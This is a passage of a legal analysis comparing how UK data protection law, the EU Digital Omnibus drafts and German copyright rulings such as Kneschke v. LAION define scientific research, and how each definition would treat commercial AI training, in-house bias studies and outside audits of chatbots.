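In the 12 May debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister Lord Vallance replied that a legal definition would burden researchers and discourage curiosity-driven work. Two days later, in a Commons debate also reproduced there, the data protection minister, Chris Bryant, argued that the Frascati Manual was never meant to create binding duties. He said a scientist who repeats someone else's experiment might have to prove that the work was creative, under threat of large fines for getting it wrong. Colville had already answered part of this objection, since confirming or refuting an earlier result adds to knowledge, but he had no equally good answer on the word "creative".

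Bryant also relied on Lord Winston, a Labour peer who had worked on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). According to Bryant, Winston had argued that the amendment might have prevented IVF because many people considered the early work unethical. The example is weaker than it seems, because the amendment would only have decided which projects could use the exemptions in data protection law. A project without them could still have gone ahead under the ordinary rules. The amendment also referred to the standards that apply to researchers, not to public opinion.

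The Commons rejected the amendment on 14 May. The one-sentence formal reason, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was that "it would not be appropriate to restrict the meaning" of scientific research in the ways proposed. This fits awkwardly with ministers' descriptions of their own text. Vallance had described the reasonableness test as "narrowing not broadening" the law, and Jones had said much the same. Bryant told the Commons that the threshold had not changed.

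Jones gave the clearest statement on AI when the Bill returned to the Lords on 19 May, in a debate published on Westminster Brief. She said the provisions were not "blanket approval" for reusing personal data to train AI, and that the government intended to allow this only for "genuine scientific research" as described in the ICO's guidance. Colville thanked her for the assurance and did not press his amendment, and the Bill became law without it on 19 June 2025.

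Her assurance helps show what the government wanted, but it is not in the Act. British courts may consult a minister's statement when a statute is ambiguous, and "reasonably" might well be ambiguous enough. Even then, the statement does not specify when training a model counts as genuine research.

### What the reasonableness test excludes

The government argues that courts know how to apply a reasonableness test and that the test leaves room for expert opinion. Bryant also listed other conditions a company must meet, including a legal basis, safeguards and fairness. These are real protections, but they apply whether or not a project is scientific, so they do not show that the definition excludes much.

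Colville complained in January that an ordinary person could decide what was reasonably scientific. By May, he was more worried that the ICO or a court would have to find the description irrational to reject it, which is very hard to prove. Baroness Kidron, another peer without a party, said that she had read 14 law firms' commentaries and that none described the clause as a tightening or as no change.

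The critics' conclusion seems sounder than the government's, mainly because of the words "can reasonably be described". A project only has to be one that somebody could reasonably call scientific. If informed people disagree about a project, both views may be reasonable, and then it qualifies. The EDPB's draft is stricter about doubtful cases, since a controller must justify its claim if some of the six factors are missing.

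Kidron tested the definition's limits by asking whether it would be scientific to improve a fitness app or an airline's chatbot, or to test on children which designs keep them online longer. According to her, the minister's letter did not rule out experiments on millions of children to make a service more addictive, and left such cases for the ICO to decide one by one. If the government could not exclude that example, it is hard to name a commercial experiment that the definition clearly excludes. It probably does exclude ordinary business activity not designed as a study, and activity that is scientific only in name. The retailer that failed the EDPB's test might fail here too, although a careful statistical study of shoppers could plausibly be described as applied social science.

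Another limit may matter more: Jones told the Lords that a controller could not use the research provisions for any other purpose. If so, a company that trains a model both to learn something and to sell the result can rely on the presumption of compatibility only for the learning. The company would reply that the Act covers research carried out "as a commercial activity", so selling the result is part of the research and not a separate purpose. The word "solely" in Colville's first amendment would have settled this in his favour, but as the law stands, either reading is possible.

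That leaves much to the ICO. Its guidance already lists features that scientific research is likely to have. Jones promised a revision, which she expected to explain how the fairness and purpose limitation principles apply, and what people can reasonably expect when a company trains an AI model as part of genuine scientific research. The ICO's *What are the appropriate safeguards?* advises researchers to use anonymous information where possible.

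The ICO seems to prefer persuasion to binding orders when dealing with AI companies. In 2024, it asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta did. According to Colville, Meta had resumed by January 2025 and the ICO had made no binding order.

### The three projects under section 67

The training project has a much better chance of counting as scientific research in the UK than under the EDPB's draft. The Act's definition includes technological development and sets no conditions on ethics, independence or aim, the points on which the project is weakest. If a court consulted experts in machine learning, many would probably call the experiments science. The final run, which produces the chatbot for sale, is more doubtful, though the company could argue that a reasonable person might see it as the last experiment in the series.

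Even if the company won that argument, it would still have to rely on legitimate interest. It could use the presumption of compatibility, because it collected the posts under a contract and not by consent. But Article 84B would require it to show that the research could not succeed without the personal data it uses, and a smaller or anonymised set of posts might have answered the same scientific question. Using the posts about illness and politics would also have to be in the public interest, unless another exception for sensitive data applies. The company could point to the ICO's example of better products, but it would have to identify a benefit to the public beyond its own sales. Many companies would find it simpler to filter out the sensitive posts.

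The in-house safety study should easily meet the definition. It is applied research with a clear hypothesis, and the Act does not require the company to publish its findings or give its staff independence. Tracing bias to its source might require the original posts, which would help the company comply with Article 84B. The Act expressly refers to commercial activity, so any objection that the study is product development would be weak.

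The outside audit qualifies as research on similar terms whether a university or a consultancy carries it out. The hardest point to decide is whether putting a standard set of questions to one more chatbot is science or routine testing. As in the EU, the answer matters little to the auditor, who is not reusing anyone's data.

### Copyright keeps the commercial line

In UK copyright law, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets researchers copy works for text and data mining without the rightholder's permission, but only for non-commercial research. The exception applies whatever the type of institution, unlike Article 3 of the EU's copyright directive, but has no equivalent to Article 4, which can cover commercial mining. UK law is therefore more permissive than EU law for commercial researchers who use personal data, but less permissive for those who copy protected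 works.

Lord Freyberg, another peer without a party, feared that companies would use the new data protection definition of scientific research to claim the copyright exception. In committee, he proposed deleting the definition's words on private funding and commercial activity. In a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he recalled that the previous government had planned to extend section 29A to commercial mining and then dropped the idea, and he did not want a data protection Bill to bring it back by accident. Jones assured him that changes to data protection law "do not change copyright law", and he withdrew the amendment.

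Section 67's definition of scientific research applies only to references in the UK GDPR. Even if a court borrowed the definition for copyright law, the exception in section 29A would still cover only non-commercial research, so commercial work would not qualify, however scientific. The more realistic risk was that the government would widen the copyright exception, which it was considering at the same time.

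The government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024. In a February 2025 answer, a minister described one option as similar to the EU's approach, which lets rightholders opt out (UK Parliament, 2025). Many artists and publishers objected. In a Commons debate in May, the chair of a parliamentary committee said the consultation had presented this opt-out model as the government's preferred option. Bryant replied that ministers were open-minded and would not introduce the package unless rightholders had a technical way to protect their work. The government had by then received about 11,500 responses.

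The Lords tried to use the same Bill to make AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons rejected this more than once. According to the government's timetable for the *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the final Act instead required an economic impact assessment, a progress update and a report on copyright and AI. The report appeared in March 2026, but section 29A still covers only non-commercial research.

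Section 29A therefore does not cover the training project, however scientific it is. Many forum posts are long and original enough for copyright to protect them. Unless the forum's terms of use permit this kind of copying or another exception applies, the company could infringe its users' copyright by making the copies, even if its research is lawful under the UK GDPR.

The in-house safety study is in nearly the same position. It may make the chatbot fairer, but the company is studying its own product and hopes to sell a better one, so a court would probably regard the research as commercial. Whether section 29A covers the outside audit depends on who does it and why. A university group that saves answers containing protected passages, so it can analyse them for a public study, has a good claim to the exemption. A consultancy doing the same work for a fee probably does not, even though data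 protection law treats the two alike.

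## The definition of scientific research proposed for the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. The UK added one to its own data protection law the same year. The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The new Article 4(38) would be the GDPR's first express definition of the term, according to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* by the law firm William Fry.

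The Commission can only propose the law. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, each settle a position and then negotiate a common text. The Council has settled its position, but Parliament has not. Their drafts differ so much that the training project could plausibly count as research under one but clearly would not under another.

### The Commission's definition, clause by clause

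The Commission's definition has three sentences, which Wyber reproduces in full. The first defines scientific research as "any research which can also support innovation" and gives technological development and demonstration as examples. This is partly circular because it doesn't define "research". But it would move technological development, the example most useful to an AI company, from Recital 159 into an article, where it would bind regulators and courts.

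The Commission presumably used the phrase "can also support innovation" to mean that research can still be scientific if it leads to new products. Read literally, however, the phrase makes a potential for innovation part of the definition, and research in fields such as medieval legal history might not meet that requirement.

The second sentence sets three conditions. Research must "contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways", aim to add to "society's general knowledge and wellbeing", and follow the ethical standards of its field. None of these conditions requires researchers to share their findings. The sentence begins with "These actions", which could refer to all research or only to technological development and demonstration. The wider reading makes more sense, because the narrower one would leave every other kind of research without conditions.

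The third sentence allows research that "may also aim to further a commercial interest". A company may want to make money as well as add to society's knowledge, but the word "also" means a commercial aim cannot replace the public one. The retailer in the EDPB's example, whose aims were solely commercial, would still not meet the definition.

The Commission's definition covers three of the EDPB's six factors (ethics, aim and merit) and leaves out method, verifiability and independence. The accompanying recital does include method and verifiability, since it mentions a systematic approach as something to take into account and lists accountability among the principles of good research. It does not mention independence. The omissions favour companies, whose in-house work tends to be weakest on independence and verifiability.

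### Reuse, legal basis and notice

The Commission linked the definition to three other changes, all of which reduce the duties of anyone who meets it.

Article 5(1)(b) would state that further processing for research is compatible with the original purpose, "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", which contains the compatibility test. This is already the position in the EDPB's draft guidelines, so the change mainly removes doubt. It also makes the definition more important, because a company that meets it would be more securely exempt from the test, which the training project would probably fail.

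The change on legal basis appears only in a recital, under which scientific research "therefore pursues a legitimate interest" as long as it is lawful. This would settle whether the interest is legitimate, which is the easiest part of the legitimate interest test. A company would still have to show that it needs the data and that users' interests do not outweigh its own. The Council's drafts weaken the recital to say only that research may be necessary for a legitimate interest.

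The change to the notice rules would matter most to the forum in the training project, which currently has to tell each of its users about the new purpose. The proposal would excuse a controller that reuses its own data for research from notifying people individually if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The controller would have to protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. The UK has already made a similar change.

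The recital gives the example of a controller that did not foresee the research when it collected the data and therefore may not have contact details. The forum did not foresee a chatbot either, but it has email addresses, and under the recital it should make reasonable efforts to reach people. It would therefore probably still have to write to most of its 10 million users.

### The Council drops the definition, then tightens it

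The governments' first reaction was to remove the definition. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, replaced it with a recital listing criteria such as the purpose of the research, its method, ethical standards, transparency and verifiability. Under that recital, whether work counts as research would depend on its objective characteristics and not solely on the controller's declaration. This addresses a weakness in the Commission's text, because any company can declare that it aims to increase society's knowledge.

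The definition returned in April. In the Council of the European Union's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), the member state chairing the talks explained that several governments had asked for a common definition. It had drawn on their contributions and on the EDPB's draft guidelines, which were then two days old. It called the new definition "principle-based" and listed the principles:

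- autonomy and independence
- a contribution to the public interest and wellbeing
- the development of scientific knowledge
- a systematic method in line with ethical standards
- transparency and verifiable results

The wording is in a draft prepared for ambassadors on 22 June, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The definition now includes all six of the EDPB's factors in some form. The sentence on commercial interests and the reference to technological development have moved to a recital. Under that recital, companies may commission and carry out research, research can support innovation, and its results may have commercial uses. But researchers must be free from "undue pressure", and the controller has to substantiate its claim case by case.

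The June wording is stricter than the EDPB's draft in one respect. The EDPB treats its factors as indicators, so a controller that misses some of them can still argue that its project qualifies. The Council turned similar factors into parts of a definition, joined by "and", so on an ordinary reading a project has to satisfy them all. CIPL had warned that regulators would come to treat the indicative factors as requirements, and the Council's definition may have the same effect. The recital softens this a little by listing "elements" that one can take into account, but a recital cannot override a clear article.

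The Council also dropped the option of applying existing knowledge in novel ways. In its version, research has to generate new scientific knowledge or complement existing knowledge. This makes it harder for engineers who build something new from known techniques to qualify. It should help scientists who repeat earlier experiments, since confirming a result arguably complements what is already known.

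EU ambassadors considered a text on 7 October without adopting it, then approved a revised version, document 14756/26, on 21 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The wording of the definition may have changed between June and October. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomed the progress in the October mandate but asked for a definition with more room for basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. This suggests that the mandate still contains a demanding definition, so the June draft is probably a good guide to the Council's position.

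### Parliament's rival versions

Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the proposal, one for industry and research and the other for civil liberties. Their lead negotiators are Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). They published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026 (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). It left the Commission's definition largely unchanged.

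The agreement did not last. According to Wyber, Salla and Kaljurand have since proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Kaljurand's removes the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

Other members have also proposed changes to the definition. Wolters Kluwer counts 22 amendments, four of which would delete it. Eight keep the reference to technological development, while members from both the left and the far right would remove it. Some EPP members would add that privately funded research qualifies. EPP proposals would also replace the aim of benefiting society with that of acquiring new knowledge, whether or not the researcher has a practical use in mind. Wolters Kluwer finds broad agreement that commercial research can qualify, so Kaljurand's deletion is something of an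 exception.

Several amendments mention AI. Bart Groothuis and colleagues from the liberal Renew group would state that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems, models and agents may be a topic of scientific research if the work meets the definition's other conditions. AI work that meets those conditions would qualify without this amendment, but the amendment would stop a regulator from ruling that training a model can never be research. Tobé, Dahl and Kokalari, among others, would limit research status to uses before a system goes on the market. Only members on the far left and far right would exclude AI development altogether.

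An S&D amendment to the recitals addresses the commercial use of research data most directly. It would require researchers to keep their use of personal data "functionally separated from commercial monetization, tracking, or profiling activities". Under functional separation, researchers may receive data freely because the results will not affect the people concerned or be used to make money from them.

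The idea suits a university's study of old forum posts. It fits a drug trial less well, because the manufacturer uses patients' data to win approval for a drug it then sells. Arguably, the manufacturer sells only the drug, while the patients' data stay in the trial records. An AI company could not easily make that argument, because its product depends on patterns in the posts and the model may even reproduce some of the posts. The amendment would therefore burden AI training more than most other commercial research, although it never mentions AI. As a recital, however, it could only guide how courts read the definition.

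The main versions compare as follows.

| Version | What research has to be | Business and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | A contribution to knowledge or a novel use of it, aimed at society's knowledge and wellbeing, within ethical standards | Names technological development and allows a commercial aim; does not mention AI |
| Council, February 2026 | No definition; criteria in a recital | Recital accepts private bodies and support for innovation |
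| Council, June 2026 | Independent, systematic, ethical and verifiable, aimed at society's knowledge and wellbeing, with new or complementary knowledge | Recital accepts companies and commercial uses of results |
| Parliament's draft report, June 2026 | Largely the Commission's conditions | Largely the Commission's position |
| EPP amendments | Creative and systematic work to acquire new knowledge, with no public-interest aim | Some name privately funded research |
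| S&D amendments | Autonomous, methodical work in the public interest, with respect for autonomy and consent | Kaljurand drops the commercial sentence; a recital adds functional separation |
| Renew amendments | Autonomous work with verifiable and transparent results | Some name AI training as a possible topic of research |

Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the whole package, by Rijo's count, and Parliament had not voted on a position by late November 2026. On 27 November, Science Europe still described negotiations as "upcoming". The EU's heads of government had asked in March for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, so the EU will miss that deadline.

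### The three test projects under each version

The training project has the best chance of qualifying under the Commission's definition. Building a chatbot is technological development, and the company may pursue a profit as long as it also aims to benefit society. It could say that a helpful chatbot improves people's lives and that its technical report adds to general knowledge. The definition does not require the company's staff to be independent or outsiders to be able to check the report. The project might still fail on ethical standards, because the users never agreed to take part in a study, or on novelty, though that requirement is not very demanding if applying a familiar technique to new data is enough.

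Under the Council's June wording, the same project would probably not count as scientific research. Its managers decide what to build, and a report that gives test scores but barely describes the data does not make the results transparent. Because a project must meet every condition, a good method would not make up for either weakness. The company could still claim research status for separate experiments that its scientists design and publish.

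The EPP wording would lead to a similar split for a different reason. It does not require the company to be independent or to show any benefit to society, but it does require researchers to carry out the work in order to acquire new knowledge. The experiments meet that condition, while the final training run mainly serves to produce something to sell. The training project fails almost every condition in the S&D amendments.

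The in-house safety study would meet the Commission's definition, since it applies a method for tracing bias to a new setting and has an obvious public benefit. It would also meet the EPP's. It would have more trouble with the Council's wording, mainly because the company has published its methods but not its findings. The company can fix that by publishing the findings, and the recital lets it protect trade secrets. Independence would be harder to prove, since the researchers report to the managers whose product they are testing. The S&D amendment on functional separation would also be a problem, because the study is meant to improve a product on sale.

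A university's outside audit should satisfy every version of the definition, though its novelty would be slightly doubtful if it used a standard set of questions. The Council's reference to complementing existing knowledge would remove most of that doubt, but the Commission's phrase "novel ways" would not. A paid consultancy would be in a weaker position under the S&D amendments because its business is selling the findings.

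The amendments that end research status when a product is placed on the market could have a perverse effect. A company would have that status while it trains a chatbot and lose it at launch. If courts took the limit literally, bias checks and outside audits of a chatbot already on sale would fall outside the definition. The amendments' sponsors probably wanted to separate development from commercial operation, but a limit based on timing would protect the training run and exclude the many safety studies of systems that people already use.

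### Whether a definition helps

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, opposed the Commission's definition and welcomed its removal in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) counts the definition among the changes that would have affected the core structure of the GDPR, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls it an attempt to expand the concept of scientific research. Some members of Parliament who want to delete the definition argue that research is subject to lighter duties, so a wider definition means less protection.

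That criticism of the Commission's text is fair, because the text makes the broadest parts of Recital 159 binding and leaves out most of the tests that would limit them. It is a weaker argument for having no definition, because Recital 159 would still call for a broad reading, and the only detailed limits would be guidelines that a court could reject. The Council's June wording would restrict companies more than the law does now.

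The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, took a middle position. In their joint opinion of February 2026, they welcomed a harmonised definition because it could increase legal certainty, and they supported the change on reuse, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They also recommended clarifying the definition, according to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard. Their support is notable because the EDPS had wanted in 2020 to exclude research that serves mainly private interests.

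On behalf of Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers, universities and libraries, Wyber defends having a definition of scientific research. Without one, he argues, regulators and courts have to decide case by case what counts as research, which leaves researchers with the uncertainty they already face. He also expects other EU laws, including a possible new copyright exception for research, to borrow the GDPR's final definition.

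The proposed definition is likely to bring greater certainty only if its words are clear, and "autonomous" and "wellbeing" are not. Courts would still have to decide how much freedom a company's researchers need, although they would all be interpreting the same text. Using the definition in copyright law also carries a risk, because it was written to decide who may reuse personal data and might suit copyright badly. Even within the Digital Omnibus, the definitions of scientific research for the GDPR and the Data Act differ, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*, which prefers the one for the GDPR.

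Wyber sees a tension between the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe and a definition that might exclude core AI development. The tension is real but limited, because researchers can still do work that falls outside the definition under the ordinary rules, and a government can try to attract AI scientists without letting their employers reuse old forum posts.

Science Europe objects to the emphasis on innovation and proposes defining research by the activity and its methods. This definition would cover historians of medieval law and researchers checking someone else's result. It would also treat rigorous commercial engineering the same as basic science. Science Europe tries to prevent this by also asking for openness and scientific independence, which brings its position close to the Council's.

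Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, argues that the definition should depend on the purpose of the work, its methods and what it adds to knowledge, and that a company's research should count on the same terms as a university's or a public body's. Neither the Commission nor the Council would exclude companies as such from the GDPR definition, so his point adds little there. His criteria also do not obviously help the training project. A regulator looking at purpose would find that the company used 10 million people's posts in its final training run to make a better chatbot to sell.

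### A separate clause for AI

AI developers would have less need to argue that their work is scientific research if the Commission's separate proposal for an Article 88c became law. The article would let a company rely on legitimate interest, "where appropriate", when it needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model. The company could not do so where another law requires consent, or where people's own interests outweigh the company's.

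The Commission added safeguards to make the balance easier to defend. According to the proposal's recitals, companies should respect technical signals that restrict the use of a website's data for AI, take steps to prevent models from repeating personal data, and give people an unconditional right to object. This is stronger than the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which a company can sometimes override.

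The Council changed its mind about this clause too. In April, the presidency proposed to delete it. Regulators had already confirmed that developers could rely on legitimate interest, so the clause added nothing, and the Council of the European Union listed three further concerns from governments:

- An article about one technology would conflict with the technology-neutral design of the GDPR.
- Singling out one legal basis would suggest a hierarchy among the six and weaken the controller's duty to choose the right one.
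- An unconditional right to object might be hard to honour once data are in a model.

The June draft included the point only in a recital. By October the clause was back in the articles as Article 88bis, according to noyb's *AI* (2026).

Noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, calls the clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its view, the clause would automatically make anything a company does "in the context of AI" lawful, even with posts written decades ago or data about people who have never used its products. The Council refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the general duty of compliance in Article 24, but noyb points out that both apply anyway. If the mandate contains no other safeguards, the governments have kept the Commission's permission and dropped its strongest safeguard. Noyb also reports that Germany supported the clause. Germany voted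 against the mandate as a whole, but the objections Rudl describes were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

The claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful seems too strong, at least for the earlier wording. Both the Commission's article and the June recital kept the exception for people whose interests outweigh the company's, so a regulator could still rule against a particular project. According to Rudl, the October agreement leaves Article 6, with its right to object, as the legal basis, and that basis is rather shaky. According to White's summary, the mandate clarifies the legal ground and the need for appropriate safeguards.

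Noyb's argument about the likely effect is stronger. The GDPR currently mentions direct marketing and network security as possible legitimate interests, but only in its recitals. AI would be the only technology with its own article. A regulator that wanted to block a training project would have to explain why lawmakers' general approval did not cover it, and companies would cite the article in disputes.

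The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data, which would cover developing and operating AI. The Council of the European Union kept the exception in June but limited it to data that are present only incidentally. A company must take measures to keep sensitive data out, such as filtering during collection, and remove any it finds. If removal is technically impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the company would have to re-engineer the model, it must at least stop the data from appearing in answers.

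This exception would be more useful to the training project than research status. A company that filters out posts about illness and politics could rely on it anywhere in the EU for the few posts its filters miss, whereas Article 9(2)(j) depends on a national law. The exception would not help a company that deliberately kept a discussion board about cancer in its training data.

### How much the definition would still matter to developers

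The AI clause concerns legitimate interest, which is only a legal basis. Under the June recital, a company that relies on it must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, including purpose limitation, so the forum would still have to pass the compatibility test. The main weakness in noyb's warning that companies could use everything they have collected over decades is that the same test would apply to that data, unless the final text of Article 88bis also overrides purpose limitation.

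The definition of research would therefore matter most to companies that already hold large amounts of their users' data. A forum, social network or email provider that met the definition could skip the compatibility test and might not have to notify every user individually. Such companies have a strong reason to prefer the Commission's wording, which mentions technological development and commercial aims, to the Council's.

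Article 88bis matters more than the research definition to a company that scrapes the same posts from the open web. Such a company does not need the presumption of compatibility and can already seek an exemption from individual notice. If it had a secure legal basis and an exception for stray sensitive data, it would gain little from research status beyond some extra room to keep the data longer or refuse erasure requests, and it could rarely use either for a commercial product.

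The in-house safety study is closer to the forum's situation. It reuses the same posts, and studying why a chatbot treats some groups worse is not obviously compatible with running a discussion site. The Commission's recitals name the detection and removal of bias as an interest that benefits society, which would help with the legal basis. But if the company cannot show that its study is independent enough for the Council's definition, it would have to argue compatibility in the ordinary way. Its case would be stronger than the training project's, since the study is meant to protect people like the forum's users and their posts need never appear in an answer.

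## Research organisations and training datasets: the LAION case

The research exception in Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. However EU lawmakers define scientific research in the GDPR, that definition will not extend the exception to companies.

A company could still benefit if a research organisation collected the material and published it. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, did roughly this when it released a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which developers can use to train image generators. A photographer sued, and two German courts have ruled for LAION. The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

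### What counts as a research organisation

Article 2(1) of the directive, under *Title I General Provisions*, defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or any other entity that meets three conditions:

1. Its primary goal is to conduct scientific research, or to provide education that also involves scientific research.
2. It works on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests all its profits in its research, or has a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.
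3. No company that exercises a decisive influence over it enjoys preferential access to its results.

The words "any other entity" cover associations such as LAION. An organisation fails the third condition only if the same company has both the influence and the privileged access. Recital 12 gives the example of a company that controls the organisation as a shareholder or member.

Under Recital 11, a research organisation can work with business without losing the exception. According to the recital, EU research policy encourages public-private partnerships, and research organisations may rely on their private partners to carry out the mining, including by using the partners' technology.

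EU rules on state aid, meaning public subsidies to business, contain a similar definition of a research organisation. Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* discusses a case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the primary goal as the key criterion and required the organisation to pursue it "in complete independence". The copyright definition does not mention independence. The state aid rule also applies to companies that "can exert" a decisive influence, whereas the copyright directive refers to a company that "exercises" one. The Court might well interpret the two alike, but on the wording alone the copyright condition is easier to meet.

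Germany implemented Article 3 in section 60d of its Copyright Act. Section 60d covers universities, research institutes and other institutions that conduct scientific research. According to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024), an institution must also either pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest its profits in research or act in the public interest. The German text does not require research to be the institution's primary goal.

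Section 44b implements Article 4, the exception open to anyone. A rights reservation for an online work takes effect only if it is machine-readable.

### The photograph and the dataset

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, had licensed a photograph to a picture agency, which displayed a watermarked preview on its website. LAION downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021. According to the Hamburg Regional Court's judgment (LG Hamburg, 2024), LAION had held its founding meeting only in July 2021.

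LAION built the dataset, LAION-5B, in four steps:

1. It took an existing American dataset that listed the web addresses of images along with text descriptions.
2. It downloaded the images from those addresses.
3. It used software to compare each image with its description and discarded the pairs that did not match well enough.
4. It saved the addresses and descriptions of the remaining images, but not the images themselves, in a new dataset.

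The agency's terms of use forbade visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on its website, for example to download or scrape content. Kneschke asked LAION to remove his images from the training data, then sued for an injunction on 27 April 2023, according to Hahn in *Stock photographer sues AI association LAION*.

The lawsuit concerns only the copy that LAION made in the second step. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* stresses that this was preparation, not the training of a model. LAION could not rely on the German exception for temporary technical copies, because the Regional Court found that it had downloaded the images deliberately in order to analyse them. It therefore needed to rely on either section 44b or section 60d.

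### Why building a dataset counted as research

Both exceptions require text and data mining, and both Hamburg courts found it in the third step, when LAION compared images with their descriptions to learn whether they matched. The courts accepted this as information about a correlation.

Some German scholars argue that the exceptions cover only information hidden in the data, and not the creative content that generative AI uses. The Regional Court doubted that anyone could draw this line clearly for digitised works. It also distinguished three stages: building a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make new images. Nobody could foresee how well the later stages would work when LAION built the dataset, so the court refused to judge the building of the dataset by the model's later use.

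The court then defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. It reasoned that this includes collecting data in order to draw conclusions later. The dataset may not have produced any knowledge by itself, but LAION had published it free of charge, so researchers working on neural networks could use it. The court considered this enough to count as scientific research, so it did not need to decide whether LAION also developed its own models.

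The Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), described the creation of the dataset as a methodical and verifiable process aimed at gaining knowledge later, and classed it as applied research. The court also credited LAION's new filtering methods, such as its use of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court considered this scientific work in its own right and not just a technical service for others. This reasoning is firmer than the Regional Court's because it does not depend on what others do with the dataset. It would be less help to a dataset builder that applied only standard filters.

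The Regional Court had added that research need not succeed to count as research. Manteghi (2025), in *Kneschke vs. LAION*, finds this controversial. She argues that scientific research normally advances science, and that a court that treats the dataset as separate from model training should ask whether the dataset later contributed to successful research.

A strict requirement that research succeed would be unworkable, because whoever copies a work needs to know at that moment whether the copying is lawful. Failed experiments are also still science. But Manteghi is right that the court required very little. If free publication is enough to show a research aim, almost any free dataset qualifies, including one that interests only product developers. Under the EDPB's stricter draft guidelines on the GDPR, preparing data counts as research only if it has a clear scientific objective. A copyright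 court could similarly ask which research questions a dataset was meant to help answer, without waiting for the results.

Lawyers disagree about whether the appeal judgment covers AI training. Bird & Bird reports that the court applied the TDM exception to the training of generative AI. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court also regarded the later use of the dataset for training as applied research. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes that the judges ruled only on the steps before training.

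The last reading seems right on TDM. According to a Federal Court of Justice press release of 20 May 2026, the appeal judges considered it irrelevant whether training would count as TDM. CEPIC, a trade association of picture agencies, published a translation as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The Higher Regional Court's press release describes only the creation of the dataset as applied research. The judges probably meant that copying does not lose the exception just because someone may later train a model. The Munich Regional Court drew the same boundary in November 2025. According to the headnote of its ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), section 44b covers the copies that a developer makes to assemble training data, but not those it makes during training.

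### Why commercial users made no difference

Kneschke argued that LAION was not a research organisation, since its statutes committed it only to promoting research. The Higher Regional Court accepted LAION as an "other institution" that conducts research. The court also found that LAION had no commercial purpose, because it is a non-profit under its statutes and gives its results away.

That reasoning fits the German text better than it fits the directive. Article 2(1) requires an organisation's primary goal to be research or research-based education, and LAION's main known activity is publishing datasets. LAION therefore plainly meets the condition if compiling a dataset is research, but may not if it is only a service to researchers.

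Kneschke also objected that companies use the dataset to build products. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, for example. The Regional Court replied that the purpose of research depends on the activity itself, not on how a body is organised or funded. LAION's activity was to publish a dataset for free, and others' use of it did not change the purpose of that activity. The Higher Regional Court added that an open-source approach necessarily makes results available to everyone, including commercial providers.

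Open science would suffer if later commercial use counted against whoever published a dataset. A university could lose its exemption because a company downloaded its free collection of texts, and its safest course would be to publish nothing. The Regional Court reasoned similarly when it declined to count future competition from AI against LAION. It held that hardly any mining would be lawful if the possibility of helping to train a model that competes with authors were decisive, because that possibility can never be ruled out.

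Lawmakers expected Article 3 to cause minimal harm, but the harm may be greater if an AI company can use the results the next day. Kneschke received no payment, which the Higher Regional Court attributed to the legislature's choice, according to Heise's *AI Training*.

The design of LAION-5B limits the problem. The dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves, so a developer has to download the images and needs its own legal justification for doing so. A commercial developer cannot use LAION's research status and would normally have to rely on Article 4. It still benefits, free of charge, from LAION's work in finding and filtering billions of images. The argument would be much weaker for a dataset that contained the works themselves, because Article 3 permits research organisations to copy works for mining but not to publish the copies.

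The courts did not decide whether the research exemption would still apply if LAION used the datasets to develop its own commercial products. Manteghi takes the Regional Court to mean that it would. But the court found only that Kneschke had not alleged such use and that nothing else suggested it. If he had shown that LAION built the dataset partly for a product of its own, the outcome might have been different.

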